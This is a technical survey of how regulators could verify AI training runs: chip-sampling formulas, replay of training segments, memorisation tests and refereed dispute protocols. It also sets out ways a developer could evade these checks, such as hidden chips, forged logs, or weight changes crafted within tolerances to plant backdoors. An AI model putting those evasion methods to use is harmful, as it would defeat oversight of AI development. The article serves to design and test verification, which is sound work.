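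The same arithmetic applies to network traffic. Baker and colleagues suggest that taps could log a random sample of the data passing between racks, servers or perhaps individual chips. They expect the samples to show whether a cluster is running a major undeclared workload. If an undeclared job caused 1% of the packets, a random sample of 230 packets would have a 90% chance of including at least one of them. The Verifier would still have to recognise that this packet didn't belong to a declared job.

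### The number of chips to inspect

The Prover controls the chips that hold the weight snapshots, and an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's security features. Shavit therefore proposes that inspectors physically examine a random sample of chips. The inspector first compares the chip's serial number with the one the Verifier asked for, which also confirms that the Prover hasn't secretly sold the chip. The inspector then reads the logged hashes and finally looks for tampering, since most attacks on hardware leave damage that is hard to hide. The inspector can visit the data centre, or the Prover can remove the storage drives and send the servers to a neutral site.

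The Verifier needs to find only one chip with a snapshot from the forbidden run, because the Prover must then produce a transcript that explains it. Shavit's formula for the number of chips to inspect uses these quantities:

- $H$: the size of the run, in operations
- $a$: the operations one chip performs in a day
- $T$: the length of the run, in days
- $C$: the number of chips the Prover owns
- $\lambda$: the average number of snapshots per chip per day (Shavit calls this $f$)
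- $T_m$: the length of an inspection period, in days
- $p$: the target probability of detection
- $s$: the number of chips to inspect in each period

One chip performs $aT$ operations during the run, so the run needs at least $H/(aT)$ chips. A random pick from the Prover's $C$ chips is one of these with probability $H/(aTC)$. The chip must also have recorded a snapshot. Snapshots come at random moments, so a chip that worked on the run for a whole inspection period has none with probability $e^{-\lambda T_m}$. One inspection therefore finds evidence with probability

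$$x=\frac{H}{aTC}\left(1-e^{-\lambda T_m}\right)$$

The run lasts for $T/T_m$ periods, with $s$ inspections in each, so all of them miss with probability $(1-x)^{sT/T_m}$. Setting this to at most $1-p$ and solving for $s$ gives Shavit's formula:

$$s \ge \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln(1-x)}\cdot\frac{T_m}{T}$$

This is the basic sampling rule with $x$ in place of $f$, spread over the inspection periods. Shavit cautiously assumes that the Prover uses every chip at full speed. In practice, chips run below full speed during training, so a training run occupies more of them and is easier to find.

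When $x$ is small, replacing $\ln(1-x)$ with $-x$ gives a simpler formula for the number of inspections in a year:

$$\frac{365\,s}{T_m}\approx\frac{\ln\frac{1}{1-p}}{1-e^{-\lambda T_m}}\cdot\frac{365\,aC}{H}$$

The last fraction is the number of forbidden runs that the Prover's chips could complete in a year if they did nothing else. With 90% detection, 0.1 snapshots a day and monthly inspections, the factor in front of it is 2.4, so the Verifier has to inspect about 2.4 chips a year for each forbidden run the Prover has the capacity to complete.

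### A worked case

Shavit applies the formula to "Chinchilla-280B", a projected training run for a language model with 280 billion parameters. The run takes $9.9\times10^{24}$ operations, close to the EU's threshold. An H100 performs $8.64\times10^{19}$ operations a day, so the run needs 114,583 chip-days. Suppose the Prover owns 100,000 H100s and completes the run in 30 days, the length of one inspection period.

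1. The run occupies $114{,}583/30\approx3{,}819$ chips, or 3.82% of the total.
2. With 0.1 snapshots a day, a chip records at least one in 30 days with probability $1-e^{-3}=0.950$.
3. One inspection therefore finds evidence with probability $x=0.0382\times0.950=0.0363$.
4. For 90% detection, $s=\ln(0.1)/\ln(1-0.0363)=62.3$.

The Verifier has to inspect 63 chips a month, or roughly 760 a year. Shavit's table has 771:

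| Training run | Operations | H100-days | Inspections a year, 1,000 chips owned | 100,000 chips | 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | $3.14\times10^{23}$ | 3,640 | 243 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| Chinchilla | $5.76\times10^{23}$ | 6,670 | 132 | 13,300 | 1.33 million |
| PaLM | $2.56\times10^{24}$ | 29,600 | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Chinchilla-280B (projected) | $9.9\times10^{24}$ | 115,000 | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
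| Chinchilla-1T (projected) | $1.27\times10^{26}$ | 1.47 million | – | 60 | 6,020 |
| Chinchilla-10T (projected) | $1.3\times10^{28}$ | 150 million | – | – | 58 |

The table's figure of 771 probably comes from the exact formula, which gives 770.8 if the run lasts a year instead of 30 days. The approximate formula gives 771.9, which also matches if Shavit rounded down. But the table appears to assume a one-year run, because it leaves a cell blank wherever the Prover has too few chips to finish within a year, and it includes an entry of 7 for Chinchilla-280B with 1,000 chips, which are too few to finish that run in 30 days. The difference between 760 and 771 has no practical importance.

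Using fewer chips for longer does little to help a Prover avoid detection. Spread over a year, the same run needs only 314 chips, so each inspection is much less likely to find one of them. But the Verifier now has twelve rounds of inspections, so the probability of detection falls only from 90% to 89.6%. Shavit tested a wide range of cases, with runs up to 100 times longer, and found that the probability never fell by as much as 5%.

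Using more chips for less time makes detection more likely. Ten times as many chips could finish the 30-day run in three days. Only 26% of them would record a snapshot in that time, but that is about 9,900 chips with evidence, compared with 3,600 over 30 days.

The snapshot rate matters more. A very large cluster might need a lower rate to avoid constant interruptions. At 0.01 snapshots a day, only 26% of the chips used for a month would hold evidence, and the Verifier would need about 2,800 inspections a year. Quarterly inspections would give each chip longer to record a snapshot, so about 1,240 inspections would be enough, but the Verifier might discover the run two months later.

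The formula also treats all chips as equally fast. The research organisation Epoch AI counts Nvidia's B300 as about 2.5 H100s in its sales data. Suppose half of the Prover's 100,000 chips are H100s and half are B300s. A Prover that trains only on the B300s needs fewer chips, so the Verifier has to inspect about 158 chips a month if every chip is equally likely to be picked. If the Verifier makes each B300 2.5 times as likely to be picked as an H100, about 110 a month are enough.

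### Inspecting every chip in the world

Shavit also estimates the work needed to find a run of this size anywhere in the world. He assumes there are 10 million chips, more than five times the stock in 2022, and that each is three times as fast as an H100. With monthly inspections and a 90% chance of detection, the formula gives about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, this takes 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

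The figure of 1,000 chips a year per inspector, or about four per working day, is an assumption, which Shavit considers most plausible if owners bring the chips to a central place. The estimate also leaves out the staff and computers needed to check the transcripts.

By mid-2026, the world had about as much computing power as Shavit assumed, which was 10 million fast chips, equivalent to 30 million H100s. Epoch AI's sales figures add up to about 12.6 million H100-equivalents by mid-2025, and Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that 8-bit computing power grew by a factor of 2.6 over a year. Together these imply about 33 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026. Most of Epoch AI's estimates could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

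With this stock and Shavit's other assumptions, the number of inspections depends on the size of run that the Verifier wants to catch:

| Run size $H$ | Inspections a year | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{24}$ | 2.5 million | 2,500 |
| $10^{25}$ | 252,000 | 252 |
| $10^{26}$ | 25,200 | 25 |
| $10^{27}$ | 2,520 | 3 |

These figures use the H100's speed for 16-bit numbers. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the major AI companies now widely train with 8-bit numbers, and halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's peak speed. A developer training entirely in 8-bit numbers could complete the same run with half the chips, so the Verifier would need twice as many inspections, about 500,000 a year at $10^{25}$.

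Growth in the chip stock has the same effect. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues reported in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* (August 2026) that the number of AI chips in data centres was on course to grow tenfold by the end of 2028. With a fixed threshold, inspections would grow at least tenfold too. More efficient training methods also increase the number of inspections needed. If developers learn to reach a given capability with half the computation, a Verifier concerned with that capability has to halve $H$ and double the inspections.

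Frontier runs are much easier to find because they use so many chips. Epoch AI puts the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about $5\times10^{26}$ operations. With $H$ at that level, the Verifier would need only about 5,000 inspections a year worldwide. Shavit expects the runs of greatest concern to remain near the frontier and therefore detectable with few samples. This does not reduce the number of samples needed under a rule that keeps its threshold at $10^{25}$ for many years.

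Some treaty proposals don't rely on random inspections. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes continuous on-site monitoring of chip use at declared facilities. If the monitoring can't give enough assurance, the owner must switch the chips off, and inspectors check that they stay off. Continuous monitoring makes more sense than random sampling for a low threshold such as $10^{24}$, where sampling would require thousands of inspectors.

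### What the 90% depends on

The formula reaches the target probability of detection only for runs of at least $2H$ operations, where $H$ is the threshold. A snapshot from before the threshold doesn't show that the run crossed it, because the Prover could have stopped training right after the snapshot. If the run has only just crossed the threshold, the chips have had little time to record evidence of that. Shavit therefore promises detection only for runs of at least $2H$, which is $1.98\times10^{25}$ operations in the worked case.

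Smaller violations are more likely to escape detection. If a run exceeds the threshold by a fraction $r$, the Verifier catches it with a probability of roughly $1-0.1^r$, which is 37% for a run 20% over the threshold and 68% for one 50% over. Shavit notes that the regulator can halve the threshold, which doubles the number of inspections. He also argues that missing a violation of less than a factor of two may matter little, because models improve only slowly with extra computation. This argument works for a rule meant to limit capabilities but is less convincing for a legal duty that begins at an exact threshold.

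After finding a snapshot, the Verifier must also test the transcript. If a forged transcript fails those tests 90% of the time, a 90% chance of finding a snapshot gives an 81% chance of detection overall.

Owners can also weaken the guarantee by pooling their chips. Suppose ten companies own 100,000 H100s each and split the Chinchilla-280B run equally, each contributing 382 chips for a month. A Verifier that inspects 63 chips at just one of the companies has about a 20% probability of catching the run. To get back to 90%, it has to inspect 63 chips at every company. Shavit is particularly concerned about a government that forces its companies to take part. He proposes treating all owners as one Prover, which is why the worldwide estimate is so large. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes highly distributed training as a likely way to evade a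 ban on large runs.

One company's training can run on chips that belong to several others, even without any conspiracy. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their computing power from cloud companies, including Google, Amazon and Microsoft. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI could use about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, while Google owned about 5 million and rented many of them out. A Verifier that sampled only the chips OpenAI owned would miss most of OpenAI's training. It has to sample the cloud companies' chips and find out which customer used each one. At Google alone, finding a run the size of Chinchilla-280B would take about 39,000 inspections a year.

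The Verifier also needs a complete list of chips, because it can't pick a chip it doesn't know about. Shavit would create a directory of owners by monitoring chip factories and recording every sale, and the random inspections would confirm that the listed chips are where they should be. The list has to be very accurate, because a Prover with 628 hidden H100s could complete $1.98\times10^{25}$ operations in a year, and inspecting all its other chips would not reveal the run. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), covert violators might also use small secret data centres for research that an agreement restricts, and then do the larger training runs on monitored clusters.

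Chips already in use make such a list harder to compile. In 2023, Shavit wrote that manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features, and that governments might be unable to locate or upgrade them. Epoch AI's sales figures add up to more than 20 million chips by the end of 2025.

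## Re-running sampled segments and testing for forged records

To test a segment, the Verifier re-runs that stretch of training and compares its result with the Prover's. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced this check so that the owner of a stolen model could prove who trained it, and so that a company that spreads its training over other people's computers could check their work.

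### Replaying a segment

In their scheme, the Prover saves the weights every $k$ steps. For each step, it also records the settings, the data items in the batch and a hash of those items. The Verifier then replays a segment as follows:

1. It opens the checkpoint at the start of the segment and checks it against the Prover's commitment.
2. It loads the weights and everything else that affects the next step, including the optimiser state, the state of the random number generator, and the current position in the data.
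3. It fetches the items listed for each batch and checks their hashes.
4. It runs the declared code on those batches, in order, to the end of the segment.
5. It measures the distance between its own weights and the Prover's next checkpoint.

The second step requires more than a copy of the weights. *ReplayAudit* points out that leaving out any of the other items can change the course of training.

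The Verifier starts each segment from the Prover's own checkpoint, so rounding noise can build up only within that segment. To measure the benefit, Jia and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, for 78,000 steps, then repeated the run with the same starting weights and batches. The distance between the two final models was 95.5% of the distance between two models trained independently from different starting weights. When they instead restarted from the original's weights at every step, the largest error was 0.1% of that reference distance. With one checkpoint per pass through the data, or every 390 steps, the error was larger but still well below the reference distance.

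They also tried software settings that reduce the noise. These brought the error for the whole run down to 57%, but they slowed training, cost more than a percentage point of accuracy and didn't help with a larger model, ResNet-50. (Bit-exact training removes the noise altogether.)

### Setting the tolerance

If some noise remains, the Verifier has to decide how large a difference to accept. Choi and colleagues divide the difference by the distance that the weights moved during the segment. Let $W_{i-1}$ and $W_i$ be the Prover's checkpoints at the two ends of segment $i$, and let $\hat W_i$ be the weights that the Verifier reaches. The normalised error is

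$$e_i=\frac{\|\hat W_i-W_i\|_2}{\tfrac12\left(\|\hat W_i-W_{i-1}\|_2+\|W_i-W_{i-1}\|_2\right)}$$

The double bars stand for ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences over all the weights. Dividing by the average movement makes segments comparable, because weights usually move much further early in training than near the end.

Suppose the reported checkpoint and the Verifier's result lie 10.0 and 10.2 units from the start of the segment, and 0.3 units from each other. The error is $0.3/10.1$, or 3%. If the Prover had invented a checkpoint 10.0 units from the start in an unrelated direction, the two results would be about 14 units apart, and the error would be about 1.4, or 140%.

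The segment passes if $e_i$ is below a tolerance $\epsilon$. The tolerance must be high enough that the Verifier doesn't reject honest segments because of rounding noise, but low enough to catch false results. Jia and colleagues place it between the largest error seen in honest replays and the distance between two independently trained models. The top of that range is very loose, since a segment with altered data can end much closer to the honest result than an unrelated model would. Choi and colleagues re-ran training on the declared data several times and used the spread of the results as their reference.

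False alarms add up over many replays. If an honest segment fails 1% of the time, an honest Prover has a 10% chance of passing all 230 replays. With a failure rate of 0.1%, the chance is 79%. The Verifier therefore shouldn't treat one failed replay as proof of cheating. Choi and colleagues suggest re-running the segment several more times to see whether the reported checkpoint is a clear outlier.

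### Why replay alone was not enough

In the protocol Jia and colleagues proposed, the Verifier replays the segments with the largest weight changes in each pass through the data, because honest changes tend to be small and a forger's errors should be easiest to see in large ones. The Verifier also runs a statistical test of whether the starting weights look random. In their experiments, weights failed this test after an average of seven training steps for ResNet-20 and one for ResNet-50. They argued that forging a log would take at least as much computation as training the model.

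Later researchers found forged logs that pass this check and take less computation to produce than honest training, as *SciCheck* notes.

Even if the scheme has no flaws, replay tests faithfulness only in the segments the Verifier picked. It doesn't establish uniqueness, for which Choi and colleagues rely on the certified seed. To cover the remaining segments, they add tests that take so little computation that the Verifier can run them on every segment and replay only the suspicious ones.

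### Measuring memorisation

Just after a language model has trained on a text, it predicts that text slightly better than similar texts it hasn't trained on. This advantage fades as training continues. Choi and colleagues use this effect to test whether a checkpoint came from the declared data.

They compare the model's loss on a training item with its average loss on a validation set, which consists of items that the Prover must leave out of training. The seed decides which items these are, so the Prover can't choose them. Let $L(d,W)$ be the loss on item $d$ of a model with weights $W$, where a lower loss means a better prediction. Memorisation is the average loss over the validation set $D_v$ minus the loss on the item:

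$$M(d,W)=\operatorname*{mean}_{d'\in D_v} L(d',W)-L(d,W)$$

The change in memorisation over segment $i$ is

$$\Delta_M(d,i)=M(d,W_i)-M(d,W_{i-1})$$

Suppose that before the segment the model has an average validation loss of 3.25 and a loss of 3.24 on some item, and that afterwards these losses are 3.20 and 3.05. Memorisation, the validation loss minus the item's loss, has risen by 0.14, from 0.01 to 0.15. Comparing the item with the validation loss removes the model's general improvement on texts it hadn't seen.

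### The combined protocol

The Verifier receives the full transcript and applies the tests in this order:

1. It checks that the last checkpoint is the model in question and that the starting weights follow from the certified seed. If either check fails, it rejects the transcript.
2. For each segment, it draws a random 1% of the items and computes how much their memorisation changed.
3. It tests whether these items fit the new checkpoint better than items drawn from the whole dataset.
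4. It calculates an upper bound on the share of the segment's items that the Prover left out.
5. It checks that the average validation loss changes smoothly from one checkpoint to the next.
6. It compares the size of the weight change, $\|W_i-W_{i-1}\|_2$, with the changes in neighbouring segments.
7. It replays the segments that looked suspicious, together with some chosen at random.

The data-order test in step 3 works like a series of coin tosses. The Verifier estimates the median of $\Delta_M$ over items from the whole dataset, then counts how many of the segment's items lie above it. If the model hadn't just trained on this segment, each item would have an even chance of doing so. The probability that at least $t$ of $n$ items would lie above the median by luck is

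$$\sum_{j=t}^{n}\binom{n}{j}\frac{1}{2^n}$$

For 65 items out of 100, this is less than 0.2%, so the Verifier can be fairly confident that the model trained on the declared segment. The Verifier can also combine the counts from all the checkpoints, so it needs few items from each. If a segment fails, the Verifier repeats the test with a larger sample. If the segment fails again, the Verifier replays it or rejects the transcript.

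This test also supports uniqueness. The certified order depends on the data, so checkpoints that fit it are evidence that the model was trained on the declared dataset rather than any edited version.

For the bound on omitted data, the Verifier picks a small share $p$, such as 10%, and finds the value of $\Delta_M$ that 10% of the validation items fall below. Few of the items that the model trained on should fall below this value. Let $F$ be the share of a group of items that does. If the Prover skipped a fraction $\kappa$ of the segment, the skipped items behave like validation items, because the model never saw them:

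$$F_{\text{segment}}=(1-\kappa)\,F_{\text{trained}}+\kappa\,F_{\text{validation}}\;\ge\;\kappa\,F_{\text{validation}}$$

Dividing by $F_{\text{validation}}$ gives the bound:

$$\kappa\le\lambda=\frac{F_{\text{segment}}}{F_{\text{validation}}}$$

Suppose 1% of trained items and 10% of validation items fall below the value. If the Prover trained on the whole segment, $\lambda$ is 0.1, and the Verifier can conclude that the Prover skipped at most a tenth of it. If the Prover skipped half, 5.5% of the segment's items would fall below the value, and $\lambda$ would be 0.55. A high $\lambda$ gives the Verifier a reason to replay the segment, but it doesn't prove that anything is missing, because $\lambda$ is only an upper limit.

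Choi and colleagues do not specify how far the validation loss or the weight change may differ from neighbouring values before the Verifier replays a segment. A strict threshold leads to more replays of honest segments.

The random replays in step 7 are meant to catch a Prover that adds undeclared data to every segment. This would make all the weight changes larger than they should be, so none would stand out from its neighbours. Re-running almost any segment would reveal the difference.

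### What the tests caught

The main experiments used a GPT-2 language model with 124 million parameters. Choi and colleagues trained it on web text for 18,000 steps, or about 8.8 billion tokens, and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also used three models from the Pythia family, with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. The research group EleutherAI had published these models' checkpoints and the exact order of their training data.

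In honest runs, average memorisation of a segment peaked at the checkpoint immediately after it. The pattern also appeared when a GPT-2 model went through its data twice, and it disappeared when the researchers compared the checkpoints with a different data order. It was clearer in larger models. With the 1-billion-parameter model, a sample of 0.1% of the data was enough to see it, and it was still clear in the last few checkpoints. In the 70-million-parameter model it became faint near the end of training. (The learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, is lowest then.)

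They then created four kinds of false transcript.

To test joined runs, researchers switched from one GPT-2 run to another after the ninth checkpoint and presented the two as a single run. Random replay would usually miss the single false segment, but the weight change there was far larger than in neighbouring segments. Memorisation of earlier data also stopped abruptly, because the second model had never trained on the first model's segments. To detect this loss of memorisation, the Verifier has to compute losses at several neighbouring checkpoints, which adds computation to the basic protocol.

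A Prover might take weighted averages of two real checkpoints and present these interpolated checkpoints as the results of training. Choi and colleagues chose averages so that the validation loss looked normal and the weights changed gradually. The memorisation test still detected them using 1% of the data, because they didn't have the usual peak for the declared segment. The result was the same with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model.

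Added data was harder to detect. The researchers added either 50% more web text or 5% more data as computer code to one segment. The memorisation test showed nothing unusual, because the Verifier can test only the items it knows about. But the weight change in the altered segment was suspiciously large, and replay confirmed that the declared data didn't produce the reported checkpoint. On the smallest Pythia model, replay detected an addition of one thirty-second of a segment.

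In the tests for omitted data, 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment was skipped. With 1% of the data and 20 random seeds, $\lambda$ consistently separated these segments from honest ones. It also worked for the two larger Pythia models but not for the one with 70 million parameters, where even honest segments had a high $\lambda$. The test can also help detect added data. If a Prover replaces declared items with undeclared ones, the number of items stays the same, so the weight change may look normal, but the missing items can still raise $\lambda$.

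The protocol doesn't detect a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, because the memorisation test can't cover undeclared items, the weight change may be too small to stand out, and random replay is unlikely to pick the right segments. It therefore can't yet show that a developer kept a particular copyrighted text out of training, or that nobody inserted a backdoor (a hidden trigger for unwanted behaviour). Choi and colleagues also list small direct changes to the weights, falsely declared settings and combinations of attacks as open problems. The protocol doesn't apply to reinforcement learning.

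These results are good evidence that the tests detect the forgeries the researchers tried, in language models of up to 1 billion parameters. They are much weaker evidence that the tests would detect a forgery by a Prover that knows the tests and designs its forgery around them.

### The cost of the tests

For each segment, the Verifier computes four sets of losses. Two are for the segment's own items, at the checkpoints before and after it. The others are for validation items and for items from the whole dataset, both at the checkpoint after the segment. (If the Verifier uses the same items for these two sets throughout, it already has their losses at the earlier checkpoint.) Each set contains 1% as many items as the segment. Computing a loss takes only a forward pass, which needs about a third of the computation of training on the same item. The tests therefore cost

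$$4\times0.01\times\tfrac13\approx1.3\%$$

of the original training. Replaying $q$ of the $m$ segments adds a share $q/m$.

For a run of 93,000 chip-days with 1,000 segments, the tests take about 1,240 chip-days. If the Verifier also replays ten random segments and five suspicious ones, the total rises by 1,400 chip-days to 2.8% of the run. With 100 segments, the same 15 replays would take 14,000 chip-days. In the GPT-2 experiment, which had 18 segments, replaying one took about four times as much computation as all the other tests.

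The 1.3% counts operations and leaves out the time to hash the dataset and load every checkpoint. For the loss tests, the Verifier can skip the optimiser state and load only the weights used in calculations, which make up a seventh of a full checkpoint in the 405-billion-parameter example. It would still have to load 810 TB for 1,000 checkpoints.

For large runs, the tests may need only a smaller fraction of each segment. In the GPT-2 experiment, 1% of a segment was about 5 million tokens, which would be 0.05% of a 10-billion-token segment. At that rate, the tests would use less than 0.1% of the training compute. This assumes memorisation is still measurable after such a long segment, when the model has had more time to forget the earliest items. With the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, longer gaps between checkpoints did raise $\lambda$ for honest segments, but only to about 0.05 at 5,000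 steps.

The Verifier also needs hardware that can reproduce a segment. If the Prover used specialised or very expensive equipment, the Verifier may not have access to anything similar.

### Checks on the declared code and data

When the Verifier replays a segment, it runs the Prover's own code. A program that copied stored results instead of training a model would reproduce those results perfectly. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that the Prover divide its code into functions with fixed roles, so that it has to follow the structure of ordinary training:

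$$g_i=\nabla_W L\big(f_{W_i}(X_i)\big),\qquad W_{i+1}=W_i+u(g_1,\dots,g_i)$$

The forward pass applies the model $f$ to the batch $X_i$ and computes the loss $L$. The backward pass computes the gradient $g_i$, which gives the effect of each weight on the loss. The update rule $u$ then changes the weights using only the current and past gradients. Adam and most other common optimisers fit this form.

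The Verifier runs each function in isolation and controls which data pass between them. It can substitute its own backward pass to check that the gradients are correct, and it can limit the length of the update rule, for example to 10,000 characters of Python. The forward pass and loss function are then the main places left to hide something, so human or AI reviewers can concentrate on those. Code in this form may run slowly. If it does, the Prover could also submit its fast version, and the Verifier could check that the two give similar results.

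Data can also contain hidden content. The Verifier could compare word frequencies with those expected for the declared kind of text, or use a trained model to look for anything unusual. It could also ask the Prover to trace a random sample to its source, such as a public dataset or a supplier. If the data are synthetic, the Prover can hand over the program that generated them. But a source may be compromised, and legitimate data of a new kind may look suspicious.

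Baker and colleagues list further constraints that a transcript could have to meet:

| Subject | What the Verifier would check |
|---|---|
| Intermediate results | Does the replay reproduce the outputs of individual layers and the optimiser state, as well as the weights? |
| Independent records | Does it reproduce values recorded by chips or network taps? |
| Timing | Did the Prover produce certain values in the declared order, or only after receiving a number from the Verifier? |
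| Performance | Do successive checkpoints improve at the rate expected from earlier models? |
| Gradients | Do different batches give clearly different gradients? |
| Sensitivity | Does changing the data, weights or training method have the expected effect? |
| Available computation | Could the Prover have had enough unreported computation to construct a forgery? |

The last constraint links replay to compute accounting. If the Verifier can account for nearly all of the Prover's chips, the Prover has little compute left for building a false transcript. The protocol then only has to withstand a forger with limited compute, which is closer to the problem Jia and colleagues set out to solve.

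Each added constraint makes forgery harder, but Baker and colleagues say it is unclear which combination would be sufficient. Some constraints are also imprecise. For example, an honest developer would look suspicious if an unusual training method improved its model faster than past trends predict. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (June 2025) gives a more optimistic assessment, rating proofs of this kind as highly feasible with less than a year of development.

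### Experiments in 2026

Tests published in 2026 used larger models than GPT-2, but fine-tuned them instead of training them from scratch. One exception is *SciCheck*, whose models had only 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. It combines a statistical check of the whole run with replay of randomly chosen segments.

In that system, the trainer reports statistics about the gradients at every step, and the Verifier compares them with statistics from its own honest run. Over 2,700 runs, this comparison exposed trainers that had tampered heavily with the gradients. But none of the statistical detectors could distinguish honest runs from invented ones submitted with copies of genuine statistics, which only replay caught. Choi and colleagues' tests are less vulnerable to copied statistics because the Verifier computes the losses itself from committed checkpoints. *SciCheck* would also require far too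 much computation for a large model, since the Verifier's own run brings the total to between 1.5 and 2.3 times that of retraining.

*ReplayAudit* examined whether auditors should replay suspicious steps first. The trainer reports the loss and the size of the weight change at every step of fine-tuning. The auditor ranks the steps by how unusual these figures are, then picks some steps to replay from the top group and the rest at random. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, the top group contained 9 of the 15 steps with an altered learning rate but only 1 of the 15 steps in which the trainer had skipped the update.

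The effect on audit time varied just as much. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, ranking cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests with altered learning rates. In a test with skipped updates, none of which reached the top group, the audit took 38% longer than one with purely random picks. The researchers also knew where the false steps were when they decided how many steps to replay, which a real Verifier wouldn't. These results support checking both suspicious and random segments, as Choi and colleagues do, but they don't establish a fixed figure for the time saved.

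*ReplayAudit* needed no tolerance because its replays were bit-exact over 2,100 steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. *OVIG* addresses the harder case in which the Prover and Verifier use different chips, so small differences between their results are unavoidable. Its Verifier replays an interval and then computes gradients on the same batch of data twice, once with its own final weights and once with the Prover's. It compares the gradients rather than the weights because the same distance between weights can have a large or small effect on the model's behaviour.

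The Verifier also checks the whole distribution of differences, because a single total can hide a large change to a few weights. *OVIG* sets separate limits at many percentiles, based on honest replays on ten types of chip, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD. For the attack tests, the researchers tripled these limits as a safety margin.

The method was tested on language, image-recognition and image-generation models, the largest of which was Qwen3-4B, with 4 billion parameters. Before the safety margin was added, the limits rejected at most 0.43% of honest steps. The method detected every case in which the trainer dropped a tenth of a batch, reused old gradients, secretly calculated with fewer digits or changed the input data.

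A more demanding test involved an attacker that knew the limits. It tried to change the model's answers on 100 chosen examples while keeping each update within the tolerance. The table shows how often it succeeded when the Verifier compared weights by ordinary distance, as in proof-of-learning:

| Steps in the replayed interval | BERT-large (text) | Qwen3-4B (text) | ResNet (images) |
|---|---|---|---|
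| 1 | 2% | 0% | 60% |
| 100 | 5% | 13% | 100% |
| 400 | 11% | 31% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 11% | 100% | 100% |

With *OVIG*'s gradient limits, the attacker never succeeded at any of these lengths. A memorisation test alone gave no protection, because the model still trained on the declared data. The attacker succeeded on 86% of the Qwen3-4B examples, the same as with no check.

The comparison doesn't cover Choi and colleagues' full protocol, which also includes replay. But that replay compares weights by distance, and their GPT-2 segments were 1,000 steps long, so the table gives reason to doubt that replay would catch this kind of manipulation. A Verifier with the same type of chip as the Prover could set a tighter tolerance and might do better. The weakness matters more to a Verifier looking for backdoors than to one checking a rule about total computation, because the attacker changed a few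 answers and didn't hide a large amount of training.

For a modelled run of one million steps that trained 25 million of Qwen3-4B's parameters, saving a checkpoint every 2,000 steps instead of every step cut storage from about 91 TiB to 46 GiB. With five verifiers each checking the same random 5% of intervals between checkpoints, the whole system added 14.3% to the computation, excluding the honest replays needed to set the limits.

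Those replays could be hard for a regulator to arrange. *OVIG* is meant for a customer who pays another company to fine-tune a model and can arrange a short honest run beforehand. The limits transferred fairly well between settings, although those set with one dataset rejected 1.1% of honest intervals from another. *OVIG* warns that they may not hold after larger changes to the model, training method or hardware. To set them for a new frontier model, the regulator would need an honest run on a comparable cluster, and the Prover may be the only party with such a cluster.

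## Narrowing a disagreement to one step

When a Verifier replays a segment and gets a different result from the Prover, outsiders can't easily tell which is wrong. In the dispute procedures mentioned earlier, called refereed delegation, a referee with very little computing power decides between two parties that ran the same computation. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts a 2013 protocol by Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum from ordinary processors to AI training. Some blockchain systems use the same idea to settle disputes over long calculations.

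### How the search works

Both parties start from the same weights and run the same code on the same data in the same order. After every step, each party hashes its weights and optimiser state. At the end of the run, each party combines its hashes into a Merkle tree and sends the root to the referee. If the roots match, the runs are identical. If they differ, the referee searches for the step at which the runs diverged.

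The two runs agree at the start and differ at the end. The referee asks both parties for the hash of their state at the midpoint. If the hashes match, the runs diverged in the second half. If they differ, the runs diverged in the first half. The referee keeps halving the remaining stretch until it finds a step $i$ where the parties agree on the state before the step but not after it. A step is a fixed function of its inputs, so at least one party must have computed step $i$ wrongly. The referee runs that one step from the agreed state and compares the result with both claims.

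For a run of 100,000 steps, halving takes 17 rounds, because $2^{17}=131{,}072$ is the first power of two above 100,000. If the parties split the stretch into 100 parts each time, three rounds are enough, because $100^3$ is a million. Suppose one party falsified step 61,803:

| Round | Points compared | Last matching state | First differing state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every 1,000 steps | 61,000 | 62,000 |
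| 2 | Every 10 steps | 61,800 | 61,810 |
| 3 | Every step | 61,802 | 61,803 |

Over the three rounds, each party sends 207 hashes, which take up less than 7 KB. Arun and colleagues send up to 100 hashes per round because that is more efficient in practice than halving.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a version for a client who suspects the company that trained its model. A trusted auditor retrains the model and compares its Merkle roots with the company's. A company that doesn't supply a requested hash in time fails the audit.

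### Storage and repeated work

Hashing the full state after every step slows training. Arun and colleagues found that hashing one state of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took about 15 seconds on a computer with an Apple M3 chip. At that rate, hashing 100,000 states would take more than 17 days. The *OPEN-1B* run hashed every step, which took about 6 seconds of a typical 28-second step. Gensyn expects to remove nearly all of this delay by hashing on the AI chips instead of the host processors.

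Arun and colleagues avoid most of the hashing. Each party saves only $N$ checkpoints during training. If a dispute arises, both parties re-run the disputed interval and save $N$ new checkpoints inside it, then repeat this at a finer scale. The share of the training that each party has to repeat is

$$\frac1N+\frac1{N^2}+\frac1{N^3}+\dots=\frac{1}{N-1}$$

Each party repeats 5.3% of the training steps for $N=20$ and 1.0% for $N=100$. In the 100,000-step example with $N=100$, each party repeats 1,000 steps and then 10. For the 8-billion-parameter model, 20 copies of the weights in 32-bit numbers take 640 GB, and 100 copies take 3.2 TB. Storing Adam's running averages as well would triple both figures.

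### From one step to one operation

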